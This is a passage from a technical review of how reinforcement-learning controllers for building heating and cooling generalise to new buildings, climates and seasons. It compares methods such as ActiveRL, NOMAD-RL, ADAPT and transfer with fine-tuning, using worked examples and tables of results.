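One experiment illustrates this with a guessing game. The policy is shown a picture of a garment and guesses what it is until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, based on the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat, and that the policy gets at most 20 guesses. Repeating "shirt" every time has an expected score of −8. Guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" has an expected score of −0.4. The best policy without memory guesses "shirt" about 55% of the time and has an expected score of about −1. In the experiment, a deep Q-learning policy repeated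 its first guess, because its first guess had always been right in training.

A preheating policy that starts at a learned time and ignores how fast the room warms can fail in a new building. A policy that starts a little early, measures how fast the room warms over the first half hour and then adjusts would waste a little energy in every training building but be safer in a new one.

Several steps are open to objection. The second is weaker if the building's behaviour changes smoothly with context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes this smoothness to generalise from a single training context, and notes that it is common in physical systems. Preheating time is proportional to C, so a policy trained at 2 and 6 kWh/K that interpolates between them would be right at 4. The data don't rule out other possibilities, but physics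 makes them unlikely.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the third step does no harm if one policy is best in every process that remains possible. If energy were free, holding 21 °C day and night with a thermostat would be such a policy. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that being best in most of the processes is not enough.

The fourth step requires a correct prior over buildings, which nobody has. The policy it describes is the best one for a known distribution of buildings, but it is not guaranteed to work on a type of building that the distribution leaves out.

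The size of the loss in the guessing game is also a worst case, because the picture stays the same after a wrong guess and a policy without memory gets no new input that could change its answer. In an office, a mistake changes the temperature, which is one of the policy's inputs, so even a policy without memory can correct itself. This feedback may be one reason the policies that Manjavacas and colleagues moved between climates lost only 1% to 14%.

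Ghosh and colleagues tested a training method based on this argument, using four video games with 200 training levels each. They trained four policies on overlapping random selections of levels, with a penalty for disagreement between them, and then combined the policies. The combination beat PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, which did not happen with the new method. Four policies combined without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less, so part of the gain came from combining policies. The experiment supports the claim about limited training settings, but it does not test whether memory is needed, because the combined policy had none.

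### Correlations that break

In a typical office, people arrive at eight, and January is cold. A policy trained there can respond to the hour instead of the number of people, and to the date instead of the outdoor temperature, without losing any reward. This causes errors on a public holiday, when the office is empty, or in Sydney, where January is hot.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes how such shortcuts arise. If two features occur together in the training data, a network may learn to use the one that is easier to pick up, even when the other is a better guide to the right action. The calendar is unusually easy to pick up in building simulations, because one weather file gives almost the same weather on each date in every episode. Yang and colleagues argue that purely data-driven models of indoor temperature also learn season-specific patterns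 and make physically implausible predictions when the weather changes.

The clearest measurements come from other fields. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. Many of the horizontal demonstrations had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations to weaken the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls raised this to 84%, which is good evidence that the link had caused the failures.

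Another way to test for a shortcut is to change the cue and keep everything else the same. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained a language model to search the web for factual questions and run code for mathematics. The factual questions always came with a particular formatting tag. When researchers added the tag to a mathematics question, the model searched the web. An equivalent test for a building policy would change the date from January to July, or shift the clock by three hours, while keeping the weather, occupancy and room temperatures the same. None of the building studies above reports such a test, so the evidence that misleading correlations hurt HVAC policies is still indirect.

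A change in the policy's actions would need careful interpretation, because preheating and seasonal comfort ranges do depend on the calendar. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes giving the policy only features that have a causal effect on the task. Removing the hour from the inputs would prevent unnecessary heating on holidays but also make preheating impossible. Adding the actual timetable as an input is a better solution.

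### Conditions outside the training data

A policy that controls temperature well rarely experiences extreme indoor temperatures. If it keeps rooms between 20 and 24 °C, it gets little practice with a room at 12 °C, so it may respond badly after the heating has failed over a long weekend. It also gets little practice with extreme weather, which is rare in most training data. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, give the hypothetical example of a controller trained in a dry climate. If the climate became more humid, the controller might raise the indoor temperature during a heatwave.

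For unfamiliar inputs, the policy's action depends on how the network extrapolates from its training, which can go wrong even when the physics is smooth. In the light building from the preheating example, warming up takes 1.9 hours with R = 5 K/kW and 1.5 hours with R = 7. Extending a straight line through these two points to a poorly insulated building with R = 3 gives 2.3 hours. Warming up actually takes 5.1 hours, so a policy that allowed only 2.3 hours would leave the office at 19.2 °C. Below about R = 2.6, the heating cannot reach 21 °C at all.

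Input scaling can also cause problems when conditions go beyond the training range. The controllers in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) receive every reading on a scale from 0 to 1. In one building, 0 represents an outdoor temperature of −10 °C and 1 represents 40 °C. A temperature of 45 °C would become 1.1, a value that never occurred in training. If the software caps values at 1, the network receives the same input at 40 and 45 °C.

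The same study explains why training from a building's old records is risky. The critic has to estimate the return of actions that the records may not contain. For example, if the old controller never started heating before 06:00, the records don't show what an earlier start would do. Each estimate also relies on the estimate for the next step, so errors build up.

Jang and colleagues estimate how unfamiliar a situation is by switching off random parts of the critic network several times and measuring how much its output varies. High variation suggests that the network had little training on similar inputs. Researchers could also test directly whether lack of experience causes failures by starting an episode in the original training building at 12 °C. A failure there could not come from a new building or climate. If adding cold starts to the training then removed the failure, lack of experience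 would be the likely cause.

### One reward formula, different trade-offs

A reward formula with fixed constants can favour different behaviour in different buildings. In the worked example from the first section, drawing 5,000 watts reduces the reward by 0.25 per step, and each degree outside the comfort range reduces it by 0.5. Turning the heating off for a step is therefore worth at most half a degree of discomfort. In a building ten times as large that draws 50,000 watts, turning it off avoids a penalty of 2.5, which is worth five degrees, so the same formula favours a much colder building.

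Researchers often adjust the constants by hand for this reason. The 2024 study of offline learning gave power twice as much weight in a mixed-use building as in a data centre. Taboga and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings with one set of weights. They divide each building's energy use by the average for a reactive controller in the same building type and climate. With their energy weight of 0.5, using energy at that average rate is penalised as much as a temperature error of 0.7 °C. With a weight of 5, the equivalent error is 2.2 °C.

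Even this correction did not make the weights equivalent. At high weights, the policies for the small office turned the HVAC system off, while temperature errors in the medium office hardly changed. Boitel and Zhang go further by comparing each episode's reward with that of a constant-setpoint controller in the same simulated building and weather.

Once a policy's weights are fixed, it no longer uses the reward, so changing the reward's scale cannot alter its actions. The change can still produce a generalisation gap. Suppose a policy trained on the small office is transferred to the large building and keeps the rooms comfortable. Another policy, trained only on the large building with the same reward formula, lets the rooms get cold and earns a higher reward. The transferred policy then appears to have failed, although the occupants would prefer it. Training one policy on both buildings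 at once causes a different problem, because the large building's penalties are much larger and can dominate the updates.

To check for this cause, researchers could rescale the reward so that a degree of discomfort is worth the same share of normal energy use in both buildings, then retrain the specialist and measure the gap again. If most of the gap disappears, most of it came from how the reward was scaled.

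### Errors in the simulator

As Boitel and Zhang note, a policy trained in a simulator depends on that simulator's accuracy. Suppose the simulator gives the light building 8 kW of heat, but the real heat pump delivers only 6 kW on a freezing morning. This 25% shortfall almost doubles the warm-up time, from 1.9 hours to 3.7, and a policy that starts heating on the simulator's schedule leaves the office at 19.3 °C.

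This is an error in a parameter, and it has the same effect as moving the policy to a different building. Developers can prepare for it by training the policy across a range of parameter values. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) did this for a pole balanced on a moving cart, drawing each uncertain parameter from an interval around its estimated value. According to the paper, the known mathematical limits on the loss from simulation to reality require a finite set of actions. They therefore do not cover the many building policies that choose setpoints on a continuous scale.

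Other errors are in the simulator's structure, which may leave out open windows, sensor delays or a safety system that overrides the policy. PhysQ assumes a backup controller of this kind, whose settings the policy does not receive. If the simulator has no such controller, the same command can have different effects in training and in the real building, and no choice of R and C reproduces the difference.

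A simulator learned from data can be accurate in ordinary operation, but Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that such simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong in conditions outside the data they learned from. A policy that explores widely in training is likely to reach such conditions, and may learn to exploit a saving that exists only in the simulator.

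Some errors in a simulation model have little effect on how well a policy works in a real building. Kerr and Howard's policies held the real test house close to its setpoint despite the errors in their simulation models. When the task is to hold a temperature, feedback from the room temperature can correct many errors. Feedback helps less with preheating, because by the time the room is noticeably too cold, people have already arrived.

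Developers can check whether the simulator caused the failure by replaying the building's recorded weather, occupancy and control actions in it and comparing the simulated temperatures with the measured ones. If they differ, developers can correct the simulator, retrain the policy and test it in the real building again. An improvement would confirm the cause, provided nothing else about the training had changed.

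### Data, memory and extra inputs

More training data is the usual response to poor generalisation, but it does not work equally well against all these causes.

| Cause | Effect of more training data | What else may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | Not enough alone | Memory, or inputs that describe the building |
| Too few training contexts | Helps if the new contexts are different | Memory, for the uncertainty that remains |
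| Misleading correlation | Helps only if the new data break the correlation | An input for the real cause, such as a timetable |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Helps if the data include those conditions | Input scales wide enough for the new setting |
| Reward scale | No help | A reward adjusted to each building |
| Simulator error | Helps if the data come from the real building or from simulations that cover the error | Missing physics added to the simulator |

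January is cold in New York every year, so even ten more years of weather data from there would not separate the month from the cold. One year of Sydney data would, because January falls in summer there. Similarly, Taboga and colleagues use random setpoints in some tasks to break the link between the target temperature and the time of day.

When the context is hidden and the policy has no memory, training on more buildings produces a compromise. A policy trained equally in the light and heavy offices might start heating 3.8 hours ahead. The heavy office would then reach only 19.8 °C, and the light one would be warm almost two hours early. Adding a thousand more buildings would change the compromise, but the policy would still have to make one.

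Memory without varied training is not enough either. In a single building, R and C never change, so training does not teach a recurrent network to infer them. Boitel and Zhang therefore use a recurrent policy and, for each episode, randomly draw 25 properties of the building and its equipment, which they hide from the policy. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can use past observations to adapt to its context during operation, without receiving the context as an input.

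Recent experiments outside building control support this. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) trained simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then tested them at 1.0, between the training values, and at 2.0, outside their range. Methods with memory outperformed methods without it across the experiments with hidden states and hidden changes in dynamics.

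*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) reports that a model predicting the next state of a simulated environment was much more accurate when given a history of past steps. The model was trained on individual mechanisms and tested on unfamiliar pairs of them. With its weights fixed, it was right 31.6% of the time with no history and 69.3% of the time with 256 past steps as input. But when a gate should have blocked horizontal movement, the model often predicted movement straight through it, and a longer history made its predictions worse.

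## Training for unseen conditions

A policy trained on one building in one climate is not exposed to other conditions. Developers can vary the weather or the building during training, or give the policy a prediction model that incorporates some of the physics. They use these methods to try to achieve zero-shot transfer, where the policy works in new conditions without further training.

### More than one weather file

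The simplest method is to train in several climates. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) simulated a data centre with two server rooms, compared training on one climate with training on three, and tested the policies on five US weather files. They trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. The learned controller used 22% less power than the one built into EnergyPlus and kept the rooms in a similar temperature range. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* cites this work for the advice to alternate between weather files, and uses four locations for training and a fifth for evaluation.

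*Experimental evaluation of model-free reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous HVAC control* (Biemann, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) compared TRPO, PPO, SAC and TD3 in the same data centre. All four used at least 10% less energy than the built-in controller while keeping the hourly average temperature in range, and tests under other weather conditions confirmed this. SAC needed a tenth as much data as the on-policy methods. According to Manjavacas and colleagues, the policies were remarkably robust when trained on several weather models.

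This result is easier to get in a data centre than in an office. Yang and colleagues describe the simulated building as having no windows and no internal mass, with servers producing most of the heat around the clock. A change of climate mainly affects how efficiently the equipment can remove that heat. In an office, it also affects how much heat there is to remove and whether the building needs heating or cooling at all.

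Adding more US weather files also does nothing to break the link between January and cold weather.

### Choosing the weather by uncertainty

Training on every possible scenario would take an impractically large dataset, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note, so developers have to choose which conditions to include. Jang and colleagues based the choice on the critic's uncertainty. Their policy controlled the five-zone office, making one decision an hour. They wanted it to do well in ordinary Arizona weather and still cope with a heatwave or a cold snap.

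Because Sinergym's usual noise hardly changes the yearly average, Jang and colleagues altered the software so that five numbers could shift the averages of outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. Raising the first number by 5 makes the whole simulated year about 5 °C warmer. Their method, ActiveRL, chooses the five numbers before each training episode:

1. It starts from ordinary Arizona weather and estimates the critic's uncertainty from ten runs with random parts of the network switched off.
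2. It calculates a score, which is the uncertainty minus a penalty for distance from ordinary weather, and shifts the five numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score.
3. After 91 such shifts, it trains the policy with PPO in the resulting weather. Training changes the critic, so the next search can end somewhere else.

A second version, ActivePLR, also stores the weather it has used and trains again on the cases where the critic's predictions were furthest off.

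For comparison, Jang and colleagues trained plain PPO in ordinary weather only. They also tried *domain randomisation*, which means randomly varying the training conditions, in this case the weather. Each method had five runs, each lasting three million steps, or about 342 simulated years. The rule-based baseline used seasonal setpoints and switched the equipment off when the office was empty.

In ordinary Arizona weather, domain randomisation earned a reward 9% better than the rule's, plain PPO did 8% better than domain randomisation, and ActivePLR did 9% better than plain PPO. If the rule's total penalty is 100, theirs are about 91, 84 and 76 respectively. Jang and colleagues also invented five kinds of extreme weather: a hot drought, a humid heatwave, a cold snap, a wet storm and an erratic year. In these, domain randomisation did about as well as the rule and again worse than plain PPO.

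Randomly varying the weather was therefore worse than not varying it. Jang and colleagues suspect that the random weather was too unrealistic to be useful. Temperature could range from −31 to 61 °C and humidity from 3% to 100%, so independent draws could combine 55 °C with 95% humidity, which does not happen anywhere on Earth. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They varied the penalty for distance from ordinary weather, expecting a stronger penalty to help in ordinary weather and hurt in the extremes, but it helped in both.

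ActivePLR was designed for extreme weather, but its advantage over plain PPO was larger in ordinary weather. It beat PPO's reward by 9% in ordinary weather and by 3% on average across all six test conditions, so its average lead in the extremes must have been below 3%. Comfort improved more than reward, with 15% fewer days that broke the comfort standard.

To check that the invented extremes had not distorted the results, Jang and colleagues ran the policies in 120 more weather patterns based on files from across the United States. ActiveRL beat plain PPO in all 120, by a median of 5%, and beat the rule-based controller by a median of 24%. Each test year was Arizona's weather with its averages and random noise adjusted to resemble another place. A northern city would have had Arizona's seasonal pattern at lower temperatures, which is easier for a policy trained on Arizona weather than real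 northern weather. Jang and colleagues did not train separate policies for each location, so the remaining generalisation gap is unknown.

They also tested the policies on a more detailed simulation, as a substitute for a real building. It used 15-minute steps, while training had used hourly ones. The reward fell by 8.5% for plain PPO, about 7% for domain randomisation, 6.1% for ActiveRL and 3.1% for ActivePLR. Training on varied weather apparently gave some protection against an error unrelated to the weather. But a finer time step is a small change compared with the errors a real building would expose, such as a heat pump that delivers less heat than it did in the simulation.

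Choosing difficult weather on purpose makes it more common in training than in reality, so the policy may learn to expect it. A correction exists, but it requires restarting the simulator at every step. Sinergym takes about three seconds to restart, so the restarts alone would have taken 104 days.

### NOMAD-RL and its 25 random parameters

Boitel and Zhang developed NOMAD-RL, a controller for zones that differ in hidden properties such as insulation and heat capacity. At each step, the policy receives the zone's temperature and power use, the comfort limits, the outdoor conditions, the occupancy, the electricity price and short forecasts. It then moves the thermostat setpoint up or down within a safe range, and an ordinary feedback controller runs the heat pump. Boitel and Zhang chose this arrangement partly because zones with different physics behave more alike when a thermostat controls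 them.

Their simulator describes a zone with 25 numbers, which cover the walls, the internal mass, the heat pump and the settings of the feedback controller. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw the 25 numbers from a probability distribution at the start of each episode, and train the policy in the resulting zones without giving it the numbers. The policy is recurrent, so it can learn to infer a zone's properties from past readings.
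2. Draw candidate zones evenly from the whole permitted range, and adjust each one a little to raise its score.
3. Turn the scores into weights, so that better candidates count for more.
4. Refit the distribution to the weighted candidates, with a limit on how far it can move in one round.

The score of a candidate zone ξ is

U(ξ) = J(ξ) − λ_phys · C_P(ξ) − λ_sur · log p(ξ)

J is the current policy's return in the zone, C_P is a penalty for implausible or uncontrollable zones, and p is the zone's probability density under the current distribution. The last term is larger for zones that training has rarely used. The two λ constants set the strength of their terms. The weight of a candidate zone is proportional to e^(U/τ), so a smaller τ favours high scores more strongly. A zone that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight when τ is 1 and 55 times the weight when τ is 0.25.

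The distribution is a *normalising flow*, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into combinations of the 25 properties. It can represent properties that tend to occur together. For example, a zone with a large area of glass is often a large zone with a high heat capacity, but drawing each property independently would often give it a heat capacity suited to a much smaller zone. Jang and colleagues' failed domain randomisation illustrates the risk of ignoring such links.

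C_P penalises heat pumps with implausible efficiencies, zones that a constant setpoint cannot keep comfortable, and zones whose equipment runs at its limit too often. Zones of the last two kinds exist in real buildings, for instance in a draughty house with an undersized heat pump. Penalising them keeps training stable, but it also means the policy trains little on the zones that are hardest to control.

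The J term has a similar effect, because it favours zones that the policy already handles well. ActiveRL instead searches for conditions where the critic is uncertain. In NOMAD-RL, the bonus for rarely used zones, not the J term, moves training towards new conditions.

### One zone changed

Boitel and Zhang compared NOMAD-RL with a policy that trained only in one fixed zone. They tested each in that zone and in another with different properties. Costs were in euros and covered electricity, discomfort and running the equipment at its limits. The table rescales their percentages so that a constant setpoint costs 100 in each zone.

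| Controller | Original zone | Changed zone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant setpoint | 100 | 100 |
| Recurrent PPO trained only in the original zone | 27 | 82 |
| NOMAD-RL | 30 | 40 |
| MPC with the exact model | not reported | 27 |

In the original zone, NOMAD-RL's cost was 8.7% higher than that of the policy trained there. In the changed zone, its cost was 51.4% lower than that policy's but 46.6% higher than MPC's.

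The specialised policy also had a recurrent network, so memory without varied training did not prevent its failure. The result is good evidence that varied training helped, but it does not show that NOMAD-RL needed its memory. Testing that would require a third policy with no recurrent network, trained on the same random zones.

Boitel and Zhang tested only two single zones and one building with three connected zones, where NOMAD-RL cost 67.9% less than a constant setpoint. All the results come from what they call a preliminary training run of six million steps. They describe the changed zone as representative but do not explain how they drew it. If it came from the distribution used in training, it was a new zone but similar in kind to the training zones. Testing one zone also cannot reveal rare failures like those that Taboga and colleagues found among 100 houses.

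### Predictions under a heat balance

Yang and colleagues used physics to stop a network from learning patterns that hold only in one season. Their system, ADAPT, includes a *world model*, which is a network that predicts future sensor readings, and a policy that uses these predictions to compare actions. In their simulated office, the world model receives readings from the past half hour and predicts the next 15 minutes, assuming the last action continues. It is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in 20 steps to produce a plausible sequence of readings.

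During training, the predicted temperatures of each zone should approximately satisfy the heat balance from the first section, extended with heat from neighbouring zones and a correction for whatever the other terms leave out. A penalty keeps the correction small. Training fits the equation's coefficients to recorded temperatures, so an engineer does not have to supply them, and then penalises predictions that violate the fitted equation.

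The HVAC term shows how this can help in a new season. The office's fan units receive chilled water in summer and warm water in winter. A network trained only on summer data could learn that a faster fan always cools the room. In the heat balance, the fan's effect is proportional to the difference between the supply temperature and the room temperature, so a faster fan heats the room when the water is warm.

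Yang and colleagues trained world models on one season and tested them on the other, using a simulated seven-zone office that reproduces a real building in Hebei, China. The table gives the error in predicted room temperature as a percentage of the average value.

| World model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| ADAPT without the heat balance | 16.1 | 9.6 |
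| MambaFormer (a sequence model) | 43.2 | 34.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 45.0 | 38.2 |

The heat balance reduced the error by 28% in both directions, which suggests that season-specific patterns had caused part of the error. But ADAPT performed far better than the other two models even without the heat balance, so most of its advantage came from the diffusion model.

The constraint also has to be fairly weak. In the winter-to-summer test, the error was 6.8% at the chosen strength and 9.3% at five times that, almost as high as with no constraint. Yang and colleagues chose the strength using this same test, so the 6.8% is probably somewhat too low.

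These percentages are more useful for comparing models than for judging accuracy in degrees. If the average temperature were 20 °C, an error of 11.6% would be 2.3 °C, which is poor for a forecast at most 15 minutes ahead. Yang and colleagues may have calculated the errors on rescaled temperatures.

### Whether ADAPT's policy transferred

To see whether better predictions led to better control, Yang and colleagues combined each of the four world models with the same learning controller and tested them across the two seasons. They also tested transfer between Stockholm and Arizona using the simulated data centre. ADAPT saved the most energy and had the smallest temperature violations in both directions. As in the earlier multi-climate studies, though, the servers supplied most of the heat in both places, so an office would have been a harder test.

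It is unclear whether the policy itself transferred. According to the appendix, the world model trains first on recorded data, and its weights then stay fixed while the policy trains online for a million steps. The appendix does not specify whether the policy trained in the original setting or the new one. Yang and colleagues write that reliable predictions in unseen environments lead to "more robust policy optimization", which suggests the new setting, but they also contrast ADAPT with methods that adapt a policy after deployment, which suggests the original.

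If the policy was trained in the new setting, only the world model transferred zero-shot. A million steps is about nine and a half years of operation in the office, where each step lasts five minutes, and over 28 years in the data centre. No owner could wait that long, so the policy would have to be trained in a simulator of the new building or climate. The seasonal prediction errors do measure zero-shot transfer, because the world model's weights were fixed when it was tested on the other season.

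### The cost of breadth

A policy trained for many buildings may do worse in any one of them than a policy trained for that building alone. If it cannot tell the buildings apart, it has to choose actions that compromise between them. Even if it can, a fixed amount of training gives it less practice in each building, and a small network may not have the capacity to learn to control them all well.

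The measured effects of training on varied conditions differ. NOMAD-RL cost 8.7% more than the specialised policy in the original zone. In ordinary Arizona weather, training on random weather gave a penalty about 9% higher than plain PPO's, but ActivePLR, which also trained on varied weather, did better than plain PPO. The kind of variety mattered more than the amount in the Arizona experiments. Varying the insulation in BEAVER made almost no difference.

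A small loss in the original building can also be worth accepting. In the cost table, NOMAD-RL's cost is about 2 higher than the specialised policy's in the original zone and about 42 lower in the changed one. NOMAD-RL would therefore have the lower average cost if the chance of the zone being like the changed one were above roughly 5%. Two zones are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how a modest risk of change can justify broad training.

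Memory or context inputs could in principle recover most of the loss. Once a policy has identified its type of building, it can act much like a specialist, and the remaining loss comes from the time identification takes. If a policy needs two days of a 200-day heating season to identify its building and wastes 20% of its energy on those days, it wastes 0.2% of the season's energy, assuming it uses about the same amount every day.

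The evidence for this is still incomplete. NOMAD-RL has memory but still did worse than the specialised policy in the original zone. Taboga and colleagues' house policy improved when it received facts about each house, but it still did much worse than the specialist policies. Their node-based policy for four building types beat the reactive baseline in only some of 20 unseen buildings.

Yang and colleagues compared controllers within one building and one season. A policy that processed past readings with a transformer used 149 kWh, against 155 kWh for ordinary PPO, and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants was 10.1% instead of 12.4%. Memory may therefore help even when the building stays the same, perhaps because past readings reflect heat stored in the walls. However, the energy difference was less than twice the standard deviation between runs, with only three seeds, and the comparison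 did not test transfer.

Adding the 25 numbers to NOMAD-RL's inputs would show whether its 8.7% loss comes from failing to identify the zone. If the loss remained, the more likely causes would be too little training or too small a network.

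## Fine-tuning a trained controller in a new building

A developer who moves a policy from the building where it was first trained (the *source*) to a new one (the *target*) can leave its weights unchanged, which is zero-shot transfer, or keep training it on data from the target, which is fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can correct the policy's mistakes, but if the training happens in the real building, the occupants live with those mistakes in the meantime. A useful test therefore reports how well the policy performs in its first days, how long it takes to reach a good level, and how good that level is.

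In a small experiment, *Trans-SAC* (Huang, Assmuth and colleagues, 2026) moved a heat pump policy from one simulated home to a similar one in the same climate without further training. The policy still heated the home before expensive hours and heated less during them, but it supplied the wrong amount of heat, and the temperature often fell below the 20 °C limit. In another home with fairly similar thermal properties but a different climate, it kept the rooms comfortable much less reliably. The errors in the same-climate home look easy to correct by fine-tuning, because the policy already heats at the right times and only has to adjust how much.

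### Which weights to train

The simplest method is to copy all the weights and keep training them all. Another is to copy the weights but *freeze* some layers, so that further training changes only the rest. Developers usually freeze the early layers, on the theory that these extract general features from the readings, such as how fast a room is cooling, while the later layers turn the features into commands for a particular building. Freezing leaves fewer weights to learn from scarce data, but if the features from the frozen layers don't suit the new building, further training can't correct them.

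The number of trainable weights depends heavily on how many layers are frozen. Huang and colleagues' policy network has 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units, and two outputs for the average and spread of the action, which makes about 70,000 weights. Freezing the first hidden layer would leave about 66,000 trainable, and freezing both would leave 514.

A developer can also split the controller into a part that all buildings share and a part for each building. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *One for Many*, built an early controller of this kind for cooling systems that blow cold air into each zone. It works in two stages:

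1. The shared network receives a zone's temperature, the time and the weather, including a forecast. It chooses how much the zone's temperature should change in the next 15 minutes, in steps of 0.2 °C.
2. The building's own network receives the planned changes for all zones and picks the airflow for each one.

For the same planned drop of 0.4 °C, the second network might choose a low airflow in a small room and a high one in a large room. To train it, Xu and colleagues ran the target building with an ordinary on-off controller for two weeks and recorded how the temperature changed after each action. From these records, the network learned to predict which airflow had produced a given temperature change, without any trial and error. The shared network uses the same weights for every zone, so it can also be transferred from a building with four zones to one with five or seven.

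The table gives results for one simulated four-zone building in August. The source building also had four zones, but its layout and wall materials were different.

| Controller | Training in the target building | Time outside the limits, worst zone | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | None | 0.02% | 374 |
| Ordinary network with copied weights | None | 23.59% | 289 |
| Split network | Two weeks of records | 0.07% | 338 |
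| Split network, fine-tuned | One further month | 4.06% | 297 |
| Deep Q-learning from scratch | 150 months | 4.84% | 337 |

The ordinary network was cheap to run mainly because it left the building too warm. The split network cost 10% less to run than on-off control and kept the zones within their limits almost all the time. A month of fine-tuning cut its running cost by another 12%, but the zones were then outside their limits for most of the 5% of the time that Xu and colleagues allowed.

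Xu and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours the split design, because they trained its building-specific part on two weeks of data from the target building but gave the ordinary network none. Their model also left out heat from occupants. They found it harder to transfer a controller to a climate with more variable weather than to one with steadier weather.

### A week under the old rules

A policy that starts from random weights in a real building takes more or less random actions at first. Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2023), in *Online transfer learning strategy for enhancing the scalability and deployment*, tried to avoid this by combining copied weights with data from the existing controller. The same group at the Polytechnic University of Turin had earlier compared frozen and continually trained policies in a single office.

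The source building was a simulated office in Turin with a chiller and a cold-water storage tank. Every half hour, a SAC policy decided whether to cool the rooms and whether to run the chiller, fill the tank or draw on it. After training for 30 simulated summers, the policy cut the electricity cost in this building by 20% and total temperature violations by 69% compared with a rule-based controller.

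In each target building, the rule-based controller kept operating for the first week of June while the software stored its actions and their results in the policy's replay buffer. SAC can learn from this data because it is an off-policy method. Occupants had the usual rule-based control that week, and the policy had data from their building to train on when it took over. Coraci and colleagues call this imitation learning, although they never train the policy directly to copy the rule-based controller's actions.

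For the rest of the summer, the policy controlled the building and updated its weights only every third day, at half the original learning rate. Coraci and colleagues chose small, infrequent updates to keep the policy from overwriting what it had learned, though even small updates may make it worse at controlling the source building.

The copied weights seem to have given most of the protection against a bad start. A policy with random weights had the same stored week of records, but its temperature violations still climbed steeply for the next 10 to 15 days. The policy with copied weights had no such period. Coraci and colleagues did not test copied weights without the first week, so the value of that week is unknown.

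### Nineteen simulated offices

The 19 target offices had the same layout and kind of cooling system as the source but differed in climate, electricity prices, occupancy hours and insulation. For each one, Coraci and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with the rule, a policy that learned from scratch in one summer, and a specialist that trained for 30 summers in a model of the target. They added up the degrees by which the temperature was outside 25 to 27 °C at each step while people were present. The table shows the average total for each city.

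| City | Offices | Rule | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | 4 | 262 | 639 | 113 | 100 |
| Paris | 5 | 239 | 695 | 116 | 100 |
| Palermo | 5 | 308 | 656 | 134 | 52 |
| Helsinki | 5 | 227 | 709 | 140 | 60 |

On average over the 19 offices, fine-tuning reduced violations by 50% compared with the rule and by more than 80% compared with learning from scratch. It also cut the electricity cost by 10% compared with the rule. (One office in Paris and one in Helsinki have identical violation totals for both the fine-tuned and the from-scratch policy, probably through a copying error, but correcting it would be unlikely to change the pattern.)

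The fine-tuned policy's cost was 4% higher than the specialist's on average, but its violations were 80% higher. Coraci and colleagues describe the policy in their abstract as slightly worse than the specialist, which is fair for cost but not for violations. Most of the extra violations came from hotter Palermo and cooler Helsinki, where the policy had more than twice as many as the specialist. In the examples plotted from those two cities, it did not catch up during the summer. In Turin and Paris, where the weather is the same as in the source or similar, violations were only 12% to 16% higher than the specialist's.

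The specialist trained for 30 summers in each target, while the fine-tuned policy trained there for only one. In Turin and Paris, the specialist needed almost all 30 to match the fine-tuned policy. Training for that long in a real building is impractical, so a specialist needs an accurate model of the target, which fine-tuning on site is meant to make unnecessary.

Coraci and colleagues did not test the copied policy with its weights frozen, so their results do not show how much the fine-tuning contributed. The policy might have done well in Paris without further training, because its inputs included the room temperature relative to the setpoint and 12 hours of future prices and occupancy.

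The Turin group then extended the method to target buildings with solar panels and batteries, where the policy needs inputs that the source policy never had. In *An innovative heterogeneous transfer learning framework to enhance the scalability*, Coraci, Brandi and colleagues used model slicing, which lets a network reuse trained weights when its list of inputs changes. The fine-tuned policy cut electricity costs by about 10% and the size of temperature violations by 10% to 40%, compared with a rule-based controller and with learning from scratch. Specialists again did better, but they needed at least 15 training episodes to match it.

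### Two offices in Switzerland

*A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's next test, in two adjacent real offices in a research building in Dübendorf. They controlled the flow of warm water through pipes in each ceiling. This kind of heating is slow. In a simulation of the first office, fully opening the valve eventually warmed the room by 7.7 °C, but the first two thirds or so of that rise took 17 hours.

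The researchers trained a SAC policy in a *digital twin* of the first office, a simulation adjusted to match measurements from the real room. The policy then controlled the real office for nine days in March 2024 and continued to learn. In April the researchers copied its weights to the second office, where they had recorded two weeks of rule-based control the previous November. The policy ran there for 22 usable days and updated its weights once a day.

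The second office had different occupants and ventilation, and a comfort range of 23 to 25 °C instead of 21 to 23 °C. The policy received the difference between the room temperature and each comfort limit rather than the absolute temperature, which made the change of range less of an obstacle.

| Controller in the second office | Heating energy per day (kWh) | Average size of a violation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
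| Fine-tuned policy | 2.81 | 0.25 |
| Feedback control at 23 °C | 2.98 | 0.39 |
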